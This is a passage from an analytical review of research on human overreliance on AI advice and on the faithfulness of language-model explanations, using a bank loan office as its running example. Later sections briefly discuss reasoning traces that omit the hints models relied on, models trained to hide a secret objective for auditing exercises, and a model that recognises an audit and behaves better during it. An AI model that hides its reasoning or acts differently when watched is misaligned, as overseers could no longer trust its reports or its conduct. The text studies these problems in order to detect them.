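By this rough calculation, forced reflection raises accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by five when the AI is right. It therefore improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. With a credit model that is wrong in 15% of cases, it would slightly lower accuracy, and the bank would need another reason to use it, such as defaults costing far more than lost customers.

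The three designs didn't differ significantly from one another. *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) cites warnings from several studies that the apparent benefits of having people answer first may come from people moving towards the AI's answer, right or wrong, rather than from better thinking.

### Making advice cheaper to check

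Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested an idea close to Fok and Weld's, that people accept wrong advice when checking it doesn't seem worth the effort. They registered most of their predictions in advance. Their five experiments, with 731 people, used mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI picked the right exit 80% of the time. When it was wrong, its path to the exit went through a wall.

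Highlighting the AI's path on the maze reduced overreliance in the hardest mazes, which were 50 squares wide. It made no clear difference in the easy mazes, which people could solve themselves, or in the medium ones, where the team had expected it to help. A written version of the path ("left, up, right...") worked no better than no explanation, presumably because it took so long to trace.

In a follow-up with 15 participants, the highlighting turned blue wherever the path went through a wall, and no one accepted a wrong answer. But a program that can detect an illegal step could reject the answer before anyone saw it. The ordinary highlighting is a better guide for designers because it made the mistake visible without pointing it out.

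In another experiment, 114 people earned a bonus of either one cent or 50 cents for each correct maze, and they overrelied less when the bonus was higher. A bank that judges its officers by the number of files they close gives them a reason not to check the model's advice.

On the loan officer's screen, "two missed payments" could link to the dates and amounts, so the officer can quickly spot a payment that arrived late because of a bank holiday.

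### Explanations aimed at the likely mistake

People usually want to know why the AI chose its answer over the one they had in mind. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tried to predict that other answer in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. In their experiment, 628 people chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One model had learned from an expert's choices, and another had learned from ordinary people's choices so it could predict a likely mistake.

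For Natalie, who is 62 and wants more muscle and flexibility, the screen showed that many people would choose resistance training but the AI suggested pilates. The explanation was that resistance training might build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. An ordinary explanation instead listed everything in favour of pilates. Participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with help, then five more alone.

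| Explanation | Correct with the AI's help | Correct alone afterwards | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58% | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a predicted mistake | 56% | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with the person's own first answer | 57% | 43% | 59% |

The contrast with a predicted mistake helped people learn, but did not make them less likely to accept wrong advice. One reason may be that when the AI was wrong in the test, the alternative on the screen was also wrong, and usually worse. The gain in learning was also modest, at less than half a question out of five. A contrast with a randomly chosen exercise produced 41%, compared with 47% for the predicted mistake. That difference was not quite significant, so predicting the mistake may matter less than making some comparison.

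The third row shows that a remedy may not work when combined with another. Answering first reduced overreliance in the meal experiment, but not here. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that an argument against the person's own answer is especially persuasive. People in this group also felt less competent and less free to choose than those who saw the contrast before deciding.

In the loan office, such explanations would be most useful in training. If new officers tend to assume that a steady job matters more than everything else, practice files could show them where the bank's model makes predictions that differ from their own judgments, and why.

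### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes a larger change. He imagines two friends with good judgement. Bluster always announces an answer and defends it. Prudence asks what the other person is considering and offers evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative, but never gives an answer. Miller argues that most decision aids behave like Bluster, and that forced reflection only delays Bluster's answer.

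In his example, a system like Prudence helps a doctor examine a skin lesion by narrowing seven possible diagnoses to three, and the doctor picks one to explore. For basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the screen lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for the diagnosis, and its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against it. The doctor can then examine the other two in the same way. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for images of skin lesions.

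Miller bases the proposal on research into how experts decide. Jenny Rudolph studied trainee anaesthetists and found that those who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept every option open did little better. Trainees who formed an early idea and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. Miller recommends the approach for important, infrequent decisions by people who have time to explore, and accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions made in bulk.

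Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on house prices, which people had to classify as low, medium or high. To measure the evidence that a fact *x* provides for an option *h*, they used

*weight of evidence = log [ P(x if h is true) / P(x if h is false) ]*

A positive weight supports the option and a negative one counts against it. People who saw the weights for all three price levels, without a prediction, made better decisions than people who saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. They also accepted fewer wrong predictions but rejected slightly more right ones.

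The benefit may be smaller for a decision with only two options. Suppose 12% of the bank's past defaulters had missed two payments, compared with 4% of customers who repaid. Two missed payments then have a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, for "will default". The weight for "will repay" is the negative of that, so showing the evidence for both options adds nothing to showing it for one. An officer who adds up the lines will also have a good idea of what the model would have recommended.

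### Benk and Miller's experiment

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, showed 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words, some chosen to mislead, and asked whether a particular theme was present. Participants received advice from GPT-4 that was right 70% of the time. Each person did ten practice rounds with feedback and ten test rounds without it.

Besides accuracy, Benk and Miller measured the cut-off *c* from signal detection theory. In the earlier loan example, *c* described how readily officers accepted advice. Here it describes how much evidence people needed before saying a theme was present, and a lower value means they needed less.

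| Group | Change in *c* compared with no assistance |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations | −0.21 |
| Tools for exploring the evidence, no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

Neither accuracy nor people's ability to tell real themes from false ones differed significantly between the five groups. All three kinds of recommendation significantly lowered the evidence people required, and the explained one lowered it most. For example, someone with a *d′* of 1 and the unassisted group's baseline *c* of 1.16 would find 25% of real themes and wrongly report 5% of false ones. With a *c* of 0.82, the figures would be 37% and 9%.

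Benk and Miller call this shift a "hidden bias" because accuracy alone would not reveal it. In forensic work, their motivating example, it would mean more false accusations. But a lower cut-off isn't always worse. The unassisted group was very reluctant to report a theme. If themes were present half the time and both errors mattered equally, the best *c* would have been zero, in which case the recommendations moved people in the right direction.

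The result for exploration without a recommendation is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.21 to 0.03, so the true shift could be as large as the one from a bare recommendation. The difference in time was clearer, with people in this group taking longest, at an average of 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for a bare recommendation. For an officer with 40 files a day, an extra 20 seconds per file would add about 13 minutes.

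Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because participants who knew more about the task were better at it but had similar cut-offs. The participants were members of the public, so this is weak evidence about professionals.

### Recommendations in emergency medicine

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 35 surgeons, physicians and other providers from six US health systems. The participants worked through 12 timed cases, based on real injured children, and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They had either no support, a display that gathered the important findings as they came in, or the same display with recommendations at the end. The recommendations were right 75% of the time.

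Compared with no support, the odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with findings and recommendations. They were 1.26 times as high with findings alone, which was not a significant improvement. Neither display slowed people down.

The two displays did not differ significantly from each other, so the results don't show that the recommendations made the difference. Their results also already differed before any recommendation appeared. Among final answers that people chose while the findings were still coming in, 64% were correct in cases that would end with a recommendation and 55% in cases that wouldn't. Some people later corrected a wrong early answer, which may explain part of that gap, but the rest must come from chance or from differences between the cases.

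In about a third of decisions, people had moved on before the recommendation appeared. In the rest, it often forced them to reflect, because they already had an answer to compare it with. One emergency physician said that even a wrong recommendation was useful because "it forces me to stop and think". Twelve of the 35 people said they had ignored the recommendations. Others worried about the legal consequences of overruling one, as an officer at the bank might.

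### Letting people ask follow-up questions

Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, argues that people should be able to direct a system while they are still reasoning, by moving sliders or questioning and arguing with it. An officer could ask what the score would be with debts at 35%, then whether the postcode affected it. This fits Robert Hoffman's finding that explanations that adapt through interaction improve understanding the most.

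Koon offers principles and examples but no experiment. Better understanding also doesn't guarantee better decisions, since an officer who wants to approve a loan may ask only questions whose answers support approval. The bank could test whether the conversation itself helps by letting one group ask questions and giving another group the same answers on a printed page.

### Who bears the cost

Almost everyone in one of Miller's audiences preferred Prudence, with only three of more than 100 people choosing Bluster. But Sporsem and colleagues note that people who have to make the decisions may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation. In the meal experiment, people rated forced reflection as more complex than ordinary explanations (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5), but not more difficult. Their ratings of trust and preference were slightly lower for forced reflection, though not significantly.

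The benefits may also go mainly to people who enjoy thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, but this depends on which result is counted. When the AI was wrong, forced reflection raised the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement) from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait. Among the others, the share rose only from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Both groups improved about equally at finding the ingredient alone, from 8% to 29% among people high in the trait and from 9% to 26% among the others.

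Later studies are inconclusive. Cau and Spano asked 288 people to judge loan applications and found no significant difference in accuracy or mental effort between people high and low in need for cognition. But they showed the AI's advice immediately, so they didn't test forced reflection. In the exercise experiment, need for cognition made no significant difference either, but people who were more willing to consider opposing views learned more from the contrasts.

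### Explanations designed to win compliance

Every remedy so far assumes that the designer wants people to reject wrong advice. A bank might instead want officers to follow the score without argument, or refused applicants to accept the decision without complaint. It could encourage this without lying to them because, as Miller points out, even an ordinary contrastive explanation persuades by giving only the reasons for the recommendation and against the alternatives.

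A company could also end up with a manipulative design without intending to. In the exercise experiment, people who felt more trust in and connection with the AI accepted more of its wrong advice. A team that keeps whichever explanation users like best may therefore be selecting for compliance. Four checks would help an auditor to detect this:

- Include cases where the advice is wrong. If an explanation raises acceptance of wrong advice as much as right advice, it is persuading people without informing them.
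- Swap the explanations between cases. If people accept the advice just as often with an explanation that belongs to another file, its content isn't what convinces them.
- Compare the explanation with the full list of reasons. A display that never includes evidence against its own recommendation is one-sided by design.
- Ask how the team chose the wording. Records of tests that rewarded higher acceptance or fewer complaints are a bad sign.

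Fewer complaints could also mean that a letter is clearer. To check, the auditor could give the letter to volunteers with invented records, half of which contain an obvious error. A clear letter should lead more of the volunteers with errors in their records to dispute the decision, while a manipulative one would discourage all the volunteers from disputing it.

### Redesigning the loan officer's screen

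Suppose the bank's current screen shows the score and its two main reasons as soon as an officer opens a file. A better one might work like this:

1. The file opens without the score. If the score is between 0.40 and 0.60, the officer first has to enter "approve", "refuse" or "unsure". The screen also asks this for a random tenth of other files, because officers would otherwise learn that the question means a borderline score.
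2. The evidence for and against lending appears in two columns, and each line links to the original record. For the refused applicant, steady income is on one side, and debts at 45% of income and two dated missed payments are on the other.
3. The score of 0.42 appears last, with the share of past borrowers with similar scores who repaid. Hiding it altogether would gain little, since officers could guess it from the evidence.
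4. The officer can change any figure and see the new score.
5. For the files in step 1, the officer writes one line explaining the final decision, whether or not it follows the score. If only overrides needed a reason, agreeing would be the easy way out.

The bank can test both screens on the 100 old loans from the earlier example, where the model is right about 70 and wrong about 30. Two possible results would look equally good to someone who counted only the wrong answers that officers accepted:

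| | Current screen | New screen works | New screen only makes officers wary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 70 | 63 | 61 | 54 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 30 | 21 | 15 | 15 |
| Accuracy | 72% | 76% | 69% |
| *d′* | 0.76 | 1.13 | 0.74 |

The bank should count the new screen as a success only if *d′* rises, the total cost of errors falls, and the extra time stays within a limit set beforehand. A third group of officers should judge the same loans without seeing a score. If they still do much better than officers using the new screen on the 30 loans the model gets wrong, the screen hasn't solved the problem. The bank should repeat the test after a few months, since officers may by then be clicking "unsure" on every file just to reach the score.

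## Explaining language models to users and auditors

Suppose the bank also gives its officers a language model that reads an applicant's whole file, including letters and bank statements, and recommends approving or refusing the loan. An officer can simply ask it why, and it will reply in fluent sentences. Those sentences may have little to do with how the model arrived at its recommendation. The bank could show the officer five different things:

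| What the officer sees | Where it comes from | What ties it to the computation |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | The model writes it before answering | The model reads it while writing the answer, but the answer may also depend on things it leaves out |
| Summary of the trace | Usually a second model | Only the trace, minus whatever the summary drops |
| Justification | A model writes it after the answer | Nothing guaranteed, because the answer already exists |
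| Sources | Links to documents | Something only if the model read the documents before answering |
| Reading of internal activity | A separate tool translates numbers inside the network | The numbers are part of the computation, but the translation may be wrong |

### Evidence on faithfulness

Researchers usually test whether a trace is faithful by planting a hint in the prompt, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". If removing the hint changes the model's answer, the hint mattered, and a faithful trace should include it. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models' traces don't always include the hints the models use.

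Planted hints have become less useful for testing whether traces are faithful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that newer models follow them less often, which leaves fewer cases to examine even if the traces are no more faithful. Gains on hints may also not carry over to ordinary questions. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a method for making traces more faithful that gained 35 percentage points on planted hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

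A researcher can test a model's justification by asking which words in a text decided its answer, deleting them and asking again. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) used checks of this kind and found that faithfulness varied with the model and the dataset. A model may therefore explain its film reviews faithfully but not its loan recommendations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a model can give different answers and explanations to the same prompt. This means a single run can't establish whether an explanation is faithful.

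Readings of internal activity come from mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. The main difficulty is that a network can represent something without using it. A tool might find the applicant's postcode in the model's internal activity just because the postcode is in the file. Steerling-8B avoids this problem in its last step, which computes the output as an exact sum of concept contributions, but ordinary language models have no such step.

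### Judging answers one can't check

An unfaithful explanation could still help an officer recognise a bad answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with five groups of 25 high-school graduates. The problems came from the entrance exam for India's engineering colleges, and most of the participants couldn't solve them. Each person saw eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

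The answers and traces came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025. A second model summarised the traces, producing summaries similar to those that users of OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's models see. A third model wrote the justifications, so they could not be reports of R1's computation.

| Shown with the problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct | False trust |
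|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 54% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Answer and trace | 76% | 54% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 65% | 51% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Answer and argument for it | 75% | 58% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

The paper's tables differ by about a point on some of these figures. False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Someone who accepted every answer would score 50%.

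Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. This description fits the one-sided argument fairly well, since people who saw it accepted more right and wrong answers. It doesn't fit the trace, which raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. From the table, the signal detection measure *d′* is about 0.17 for the answer alone, 0.61 for the trace and 0.54 for the two-sided arguments, so the trace seems to have helped people at least as much as the two-sided arguments did.

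The paper also reports that traces and justifications increased false trust compared with the answer alone, yet in its own figures false trust was highest with the answer alone. Palod and colleagues attribute this result to participants' limited knowledge, but the other four groups had the same limitation.

The sample is too small to rank the explanations. Each group made about 200 judgements, so the 6.6-point gain in correct judgements has a margin of error of about ten points. The true margin is probably wider, because each person judged eight answers.

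People rated the trace helpful for understanding the AI in only 57% of cases, compared with 83% for the argument that a different model had written. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. This suggests that R1 may write more confusing traces when it is getting a problem wrong, in which case the confusion would be a useful warning. A tidy summary could remove that warning, and choosing explanations by their ratings would too.

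### Flaws in the reasoning itself

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked people whether a chain of reasoning contained an error. They had a model write sound explanations of its verdicts on 400 moral scenarios, each with a picture and a short text. They left some explanations unchanged and put one kind of error into each of the others. Eight hundred crowd workers read one explanation each.

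| Explanation | Share of people who reported an error | Trust in the system (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 16% | 3.23 |
| With a step left out | 39% | 2.86 |
| With a contradiction | 69% | 2.33 |
| With an invented detail | 66% | 2.22 |

Missing steps were the hardest errors to notice, and also the most common when Park and colleagues examined the unaltered reasoning of six models. Confident wording, such as "without doubt", cut the odds of spotting an error by about 40% compared with neutral wording, but didn't change how much people trusted the system.

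People who agreed with the verdict trusted the system more and reported fewer errors. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that people judge the reasoning by whether they like the conclusion. But finding an error could also have led people to reject the verdict. Being asked whether there was a mistake may also have made people more careful than usual, since nobody asks this of an officer reading a recommendation at work.

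Real traces are much longer than these explanations. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) surveyed nine experienced users, who complained of repetition, abrupt jumps and conclusions they couldn't connect to premises. Their tool, ReasonDiag, splits a trace into steps, checks factual claims by web search and uses a logic program to test whether each conclusion follows from its premises. It then draws a diagram of how an error in one step affects later ones.

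Such a tool might catch a contradiction or a false claim about the applicant's income, but it would miss the influence of a postcode that never appears in the trace. It also checks only whether the written argument is sound, not whether that argument produced the recommendation.

### Sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared explanations and links to sources. They gave 308 people in the US difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered them, and half of its answers were wrong. The researchers use "explanation" to mean details that support the answer, and don't claim that these details reveal how the model reached it.

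| | Neither | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Average accuracy | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

People often accepted wrong answers because the team had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, while sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

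ChatGPT wrote the explanations, but the sources came from a separate search tool, Perplexity, so they had no connection with ChatGPT's computation. They seem to have helped because people could check the answer against them, which supports Fok and Weld's view that an explanation helps to the extent that it makes an answer easier to verify. People opened a link only about a quarter of the time, so sources may help more if checking takes less effort. The links in the study were genuine and relevant, but Kim and colleagues cite research in which AI search engines often gave inaccurate ones.

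Contradictions in an explanation may also help people notice that an answer is wrong. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation was inconsistent. But the inconsistencies were not assigned at random, so the wrong answers to those three questions may have been easier to spot anyway.

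Explanations also reduced the share of people who said they would ask a follow-up question, from 71% to 28% when the answer was right and from 65% to 28% when it was wrong. An officer who reads a satisfying paragraph about the applicant's debts may never open the bank statement. It would be better to put a link to the relevant line of the statement before the paragraph.

### Predicting what the model will do next

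A regulator cares more about how the model treats other applicants than about one answer. Simulation tests address this directly by measuring whether an explanation helps someone predict a model's other outputs. Tests published in 2026 have produced conflicting results on how much a model's own explanations help.

The most favourable general result comes from Mayne and colleagues. They asked 18 models about short descriptions of people, for example whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would quit. Five other language models then predicted the answers for real cases that differed from the first in at most two facts. The team measured

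*normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)*

If predictors are right 70% of the time without an explanation and 80% with one, the explanation has removed a third of their errors, a normalised gain of 0.10/0.30, or 33%. The 18 models' explanations removed between 11% and 36.5% of the errors.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether a language model's explanations of its own answers help people and language models predict its behavior. Predictors saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no general knowledge question, then predicted its answer to an altered version. Their later study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), used pairs of different questions about the same passage. In all of these tests, baseline predictors saw the model's first answer without an explanation.

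| Test | Who predicted | Change between inputs | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues | Five language models | One or two facts about a person | 3.8 to 10.8 |
| Hong and Roth, first study | 28 people | An altered question | 2.0 |
| Hong and Roth, first study | Two language models | An altered question | About 15 (stronger model) and 31 (weaker model) |
| Hong and Roth, second study | One language model | A new question about the same passage | 18 to 24 for traces, 3 to 4 for justifications |

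The biggest difference is between people and language models, which gained more from the explanations. People's accuracy went from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could easily be chance, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. An explanation that makes people more confident without making them noticeably more accurate could do harm in a loan office. The language models may have gained more partly because they could decline to guess, and an explanation may have made them more likely to answer. They also matched people's yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses. Gains for language models are therefore poor evidence of gains for people.

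The inputs matter too. In Hong and Roth's first study, traces were no better than justifications, but in their second they were far better. A trace about a passage tends to restate facts from the passage, which help with predicting the next answer whichever model gives it. Most of the benefit came from these facts. When the judge received traces from one model, Llama, its predictions improved by 24 points for Llama's own answers and by an average of about 18 points for other models' answers.

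Mayne and colleagues found something similar when they replaced each model's explanation with one written by a different model for the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, so a plausible explanation from any capable model was nearly as useful as the model's own. Still, a model's own explanation was slightly better in all five families tested, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some access to their own workings that outsiders lack.

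Karvonen and colleagues looked for such access in another way and didn't find it. They trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour, and also trained each one to predict the other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model did. This result and that of Mayne's team can both be right, because Mayne's team tested written explanations from larger models, while Karvonen's tested yes-or-no predictions after training. In both studies, any advantage from self-knowledge is small.

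An average gain also hides some bad failures. In Mayne's study, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, explaining that it would not take active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve. The bank's model could similarly cite an applicant's debts as the reason for a rejection, then approve someone with the same debts and a different postcode. In the study's income-prediction task, though, such failures were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race or sex did.

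### Tools for developers and auditors

Developers can use specialist tools as well as a model's own explanations, but these tools also mislead people. In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues reported that data scientists trusted the charts from tools such as SHAP too much, and that few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Training in machine learning is evidently not enough to prevent such mistakes.

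Newer tools read a language model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. Sparse autoencoders break activations down into features, each with a short description. Natural-language autoencoders turn activations into sentences. Activation oracles are models that answer questions about activations.

Researchers test such tools in auditing exercises. Somebody trains a model to have a secret, such as a hidden objective, and investigators with and without the tool try to discover it. Karvonen and colleagues report that all three kinds of tool have clearly helped in these exercises. But the training may make the secret unusually easy to find. For example, if a model has learned to conceal a word, an investigator can look at the model's activations just before it replies and pick out a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation.

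Karvonen's team therefore tested the tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE, runs a model 30 times on each of many real prompts and picks out odd responses. An AI investigator edits the prompt to find the cause. For example, one model wrongly described the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30.

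The team then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Access to the three tools did not improve its predictions. Models from two other companies did no better with the tools, and trying to find better prompts and settings did not help either. The readings usually included both the feature the edit changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever linked them. For edits that did change the behaviour, only 0.6% of the natural-language autoencoder's outputs contained an explicit statement that one caused the other.

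Defenders of the tools could reply that they are meant to suggest hypotheses for an investigator to test. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested such a hypothesis. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated questions with untranslated replies. Claude Opus could guess the cause in all four cases from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases are too few to dismiss this use of the tools, but before paying for one, an auditor should ask how its hypotheses compare with guesses made from such a description.

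Anthropic nevertheless uses interpretability tools on questions that nobody can check in another way. Karvonen and colleagues cite its reports on the models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, in which it used such tools to investigate, for example, whether a model had recognised a test without saying so. Most of the examples come with warnings about how far to trust the tools. Karvonen's experiment covered only behaviour whose cause an edit to the prompt can reveal, so it doesn't prove that the tools fail on these harder questions, though the team considers the results a bad sign.

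### Giving such tools to non-experts

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) adapts two research techniques for people with no training in machine learning. One of them, the logit lens, converts the model's state at each layer into the words it is closest to predicting. PatchLens displays these words in a grid, with a row for each piece of the prompt and a column for each layer.

The second technique, activation patching, tests whether the model uses what a cell contains. The user enters two prompts that end just before a city's name, one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum, then drags a cell from the first grid to the same layer of the second. If the model completes the second prompt with "Paris" instead of "Rome", the cell held enough information to change the answer. This doesn't show that the model stores the information only there, or that the same cell matters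 for other prompts.

In the main study, 32 people used PatchLens and 29 used Transformer Explainer, a popular interactive guide to how language models are built. PatchLens users then answered an average of 7.4 of 13 questions correctly, and Transformer Explainer users answered 8.7. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.8 questions worse to 0.3 better for PatchLens, so PatchLens may have taught less and almost certainly didn't teach much more. One question used a term that only Transformer Explainer had taught. The study didn't test people beforehand or include a group without a tool, so it can't show how much either group learned.

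PatchLens users experimented more and found the work less mentally demanding. Twenty-one of the 32 wrote a prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 in the other group. But they scored lower on the test, even though they rated their own understanding about as highly (3.45 against 3.30 out of 5). In an earlier workshop with 13 philosophy students, participants found interesting patterns in their prompts but couldn't tell whether these held more generally. Someone who patches the word "debts" in one loan application would have the same difficulty.

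### Auditing the bank's language model

A regulator who suspects that the bank's language model reacts to postcodes can use CHIVE's method without access to the model's internals. The regulator runs a refused applicant's file through the model 30 times, then changes the postcode and every other clue to the address and runs it another 30 times. The runs are repeated because the same file may produce different recommendations.

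Suppose the model recommends refusal in 24 of the first 30 runs and 9 of the second 30. That drop, from 80% to 30%, is large enough to count as a real effect by the threshold Karvonen's team used. If the model's explanations mentioned only debts, they left out something that changed the result. The regulator should then repeat the test on many files. In Karvonen's study, a complete investigation of one behaviour cost about one or two dollars.

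This method can miss a problem if the bank's model recognises an audit and behaves better during one, because the edited files may all produce acceptable recommendations. Readings of the model's internal activity could reveal something that its answers and explanations don't, but the regulator would have no independent way to check those readings.
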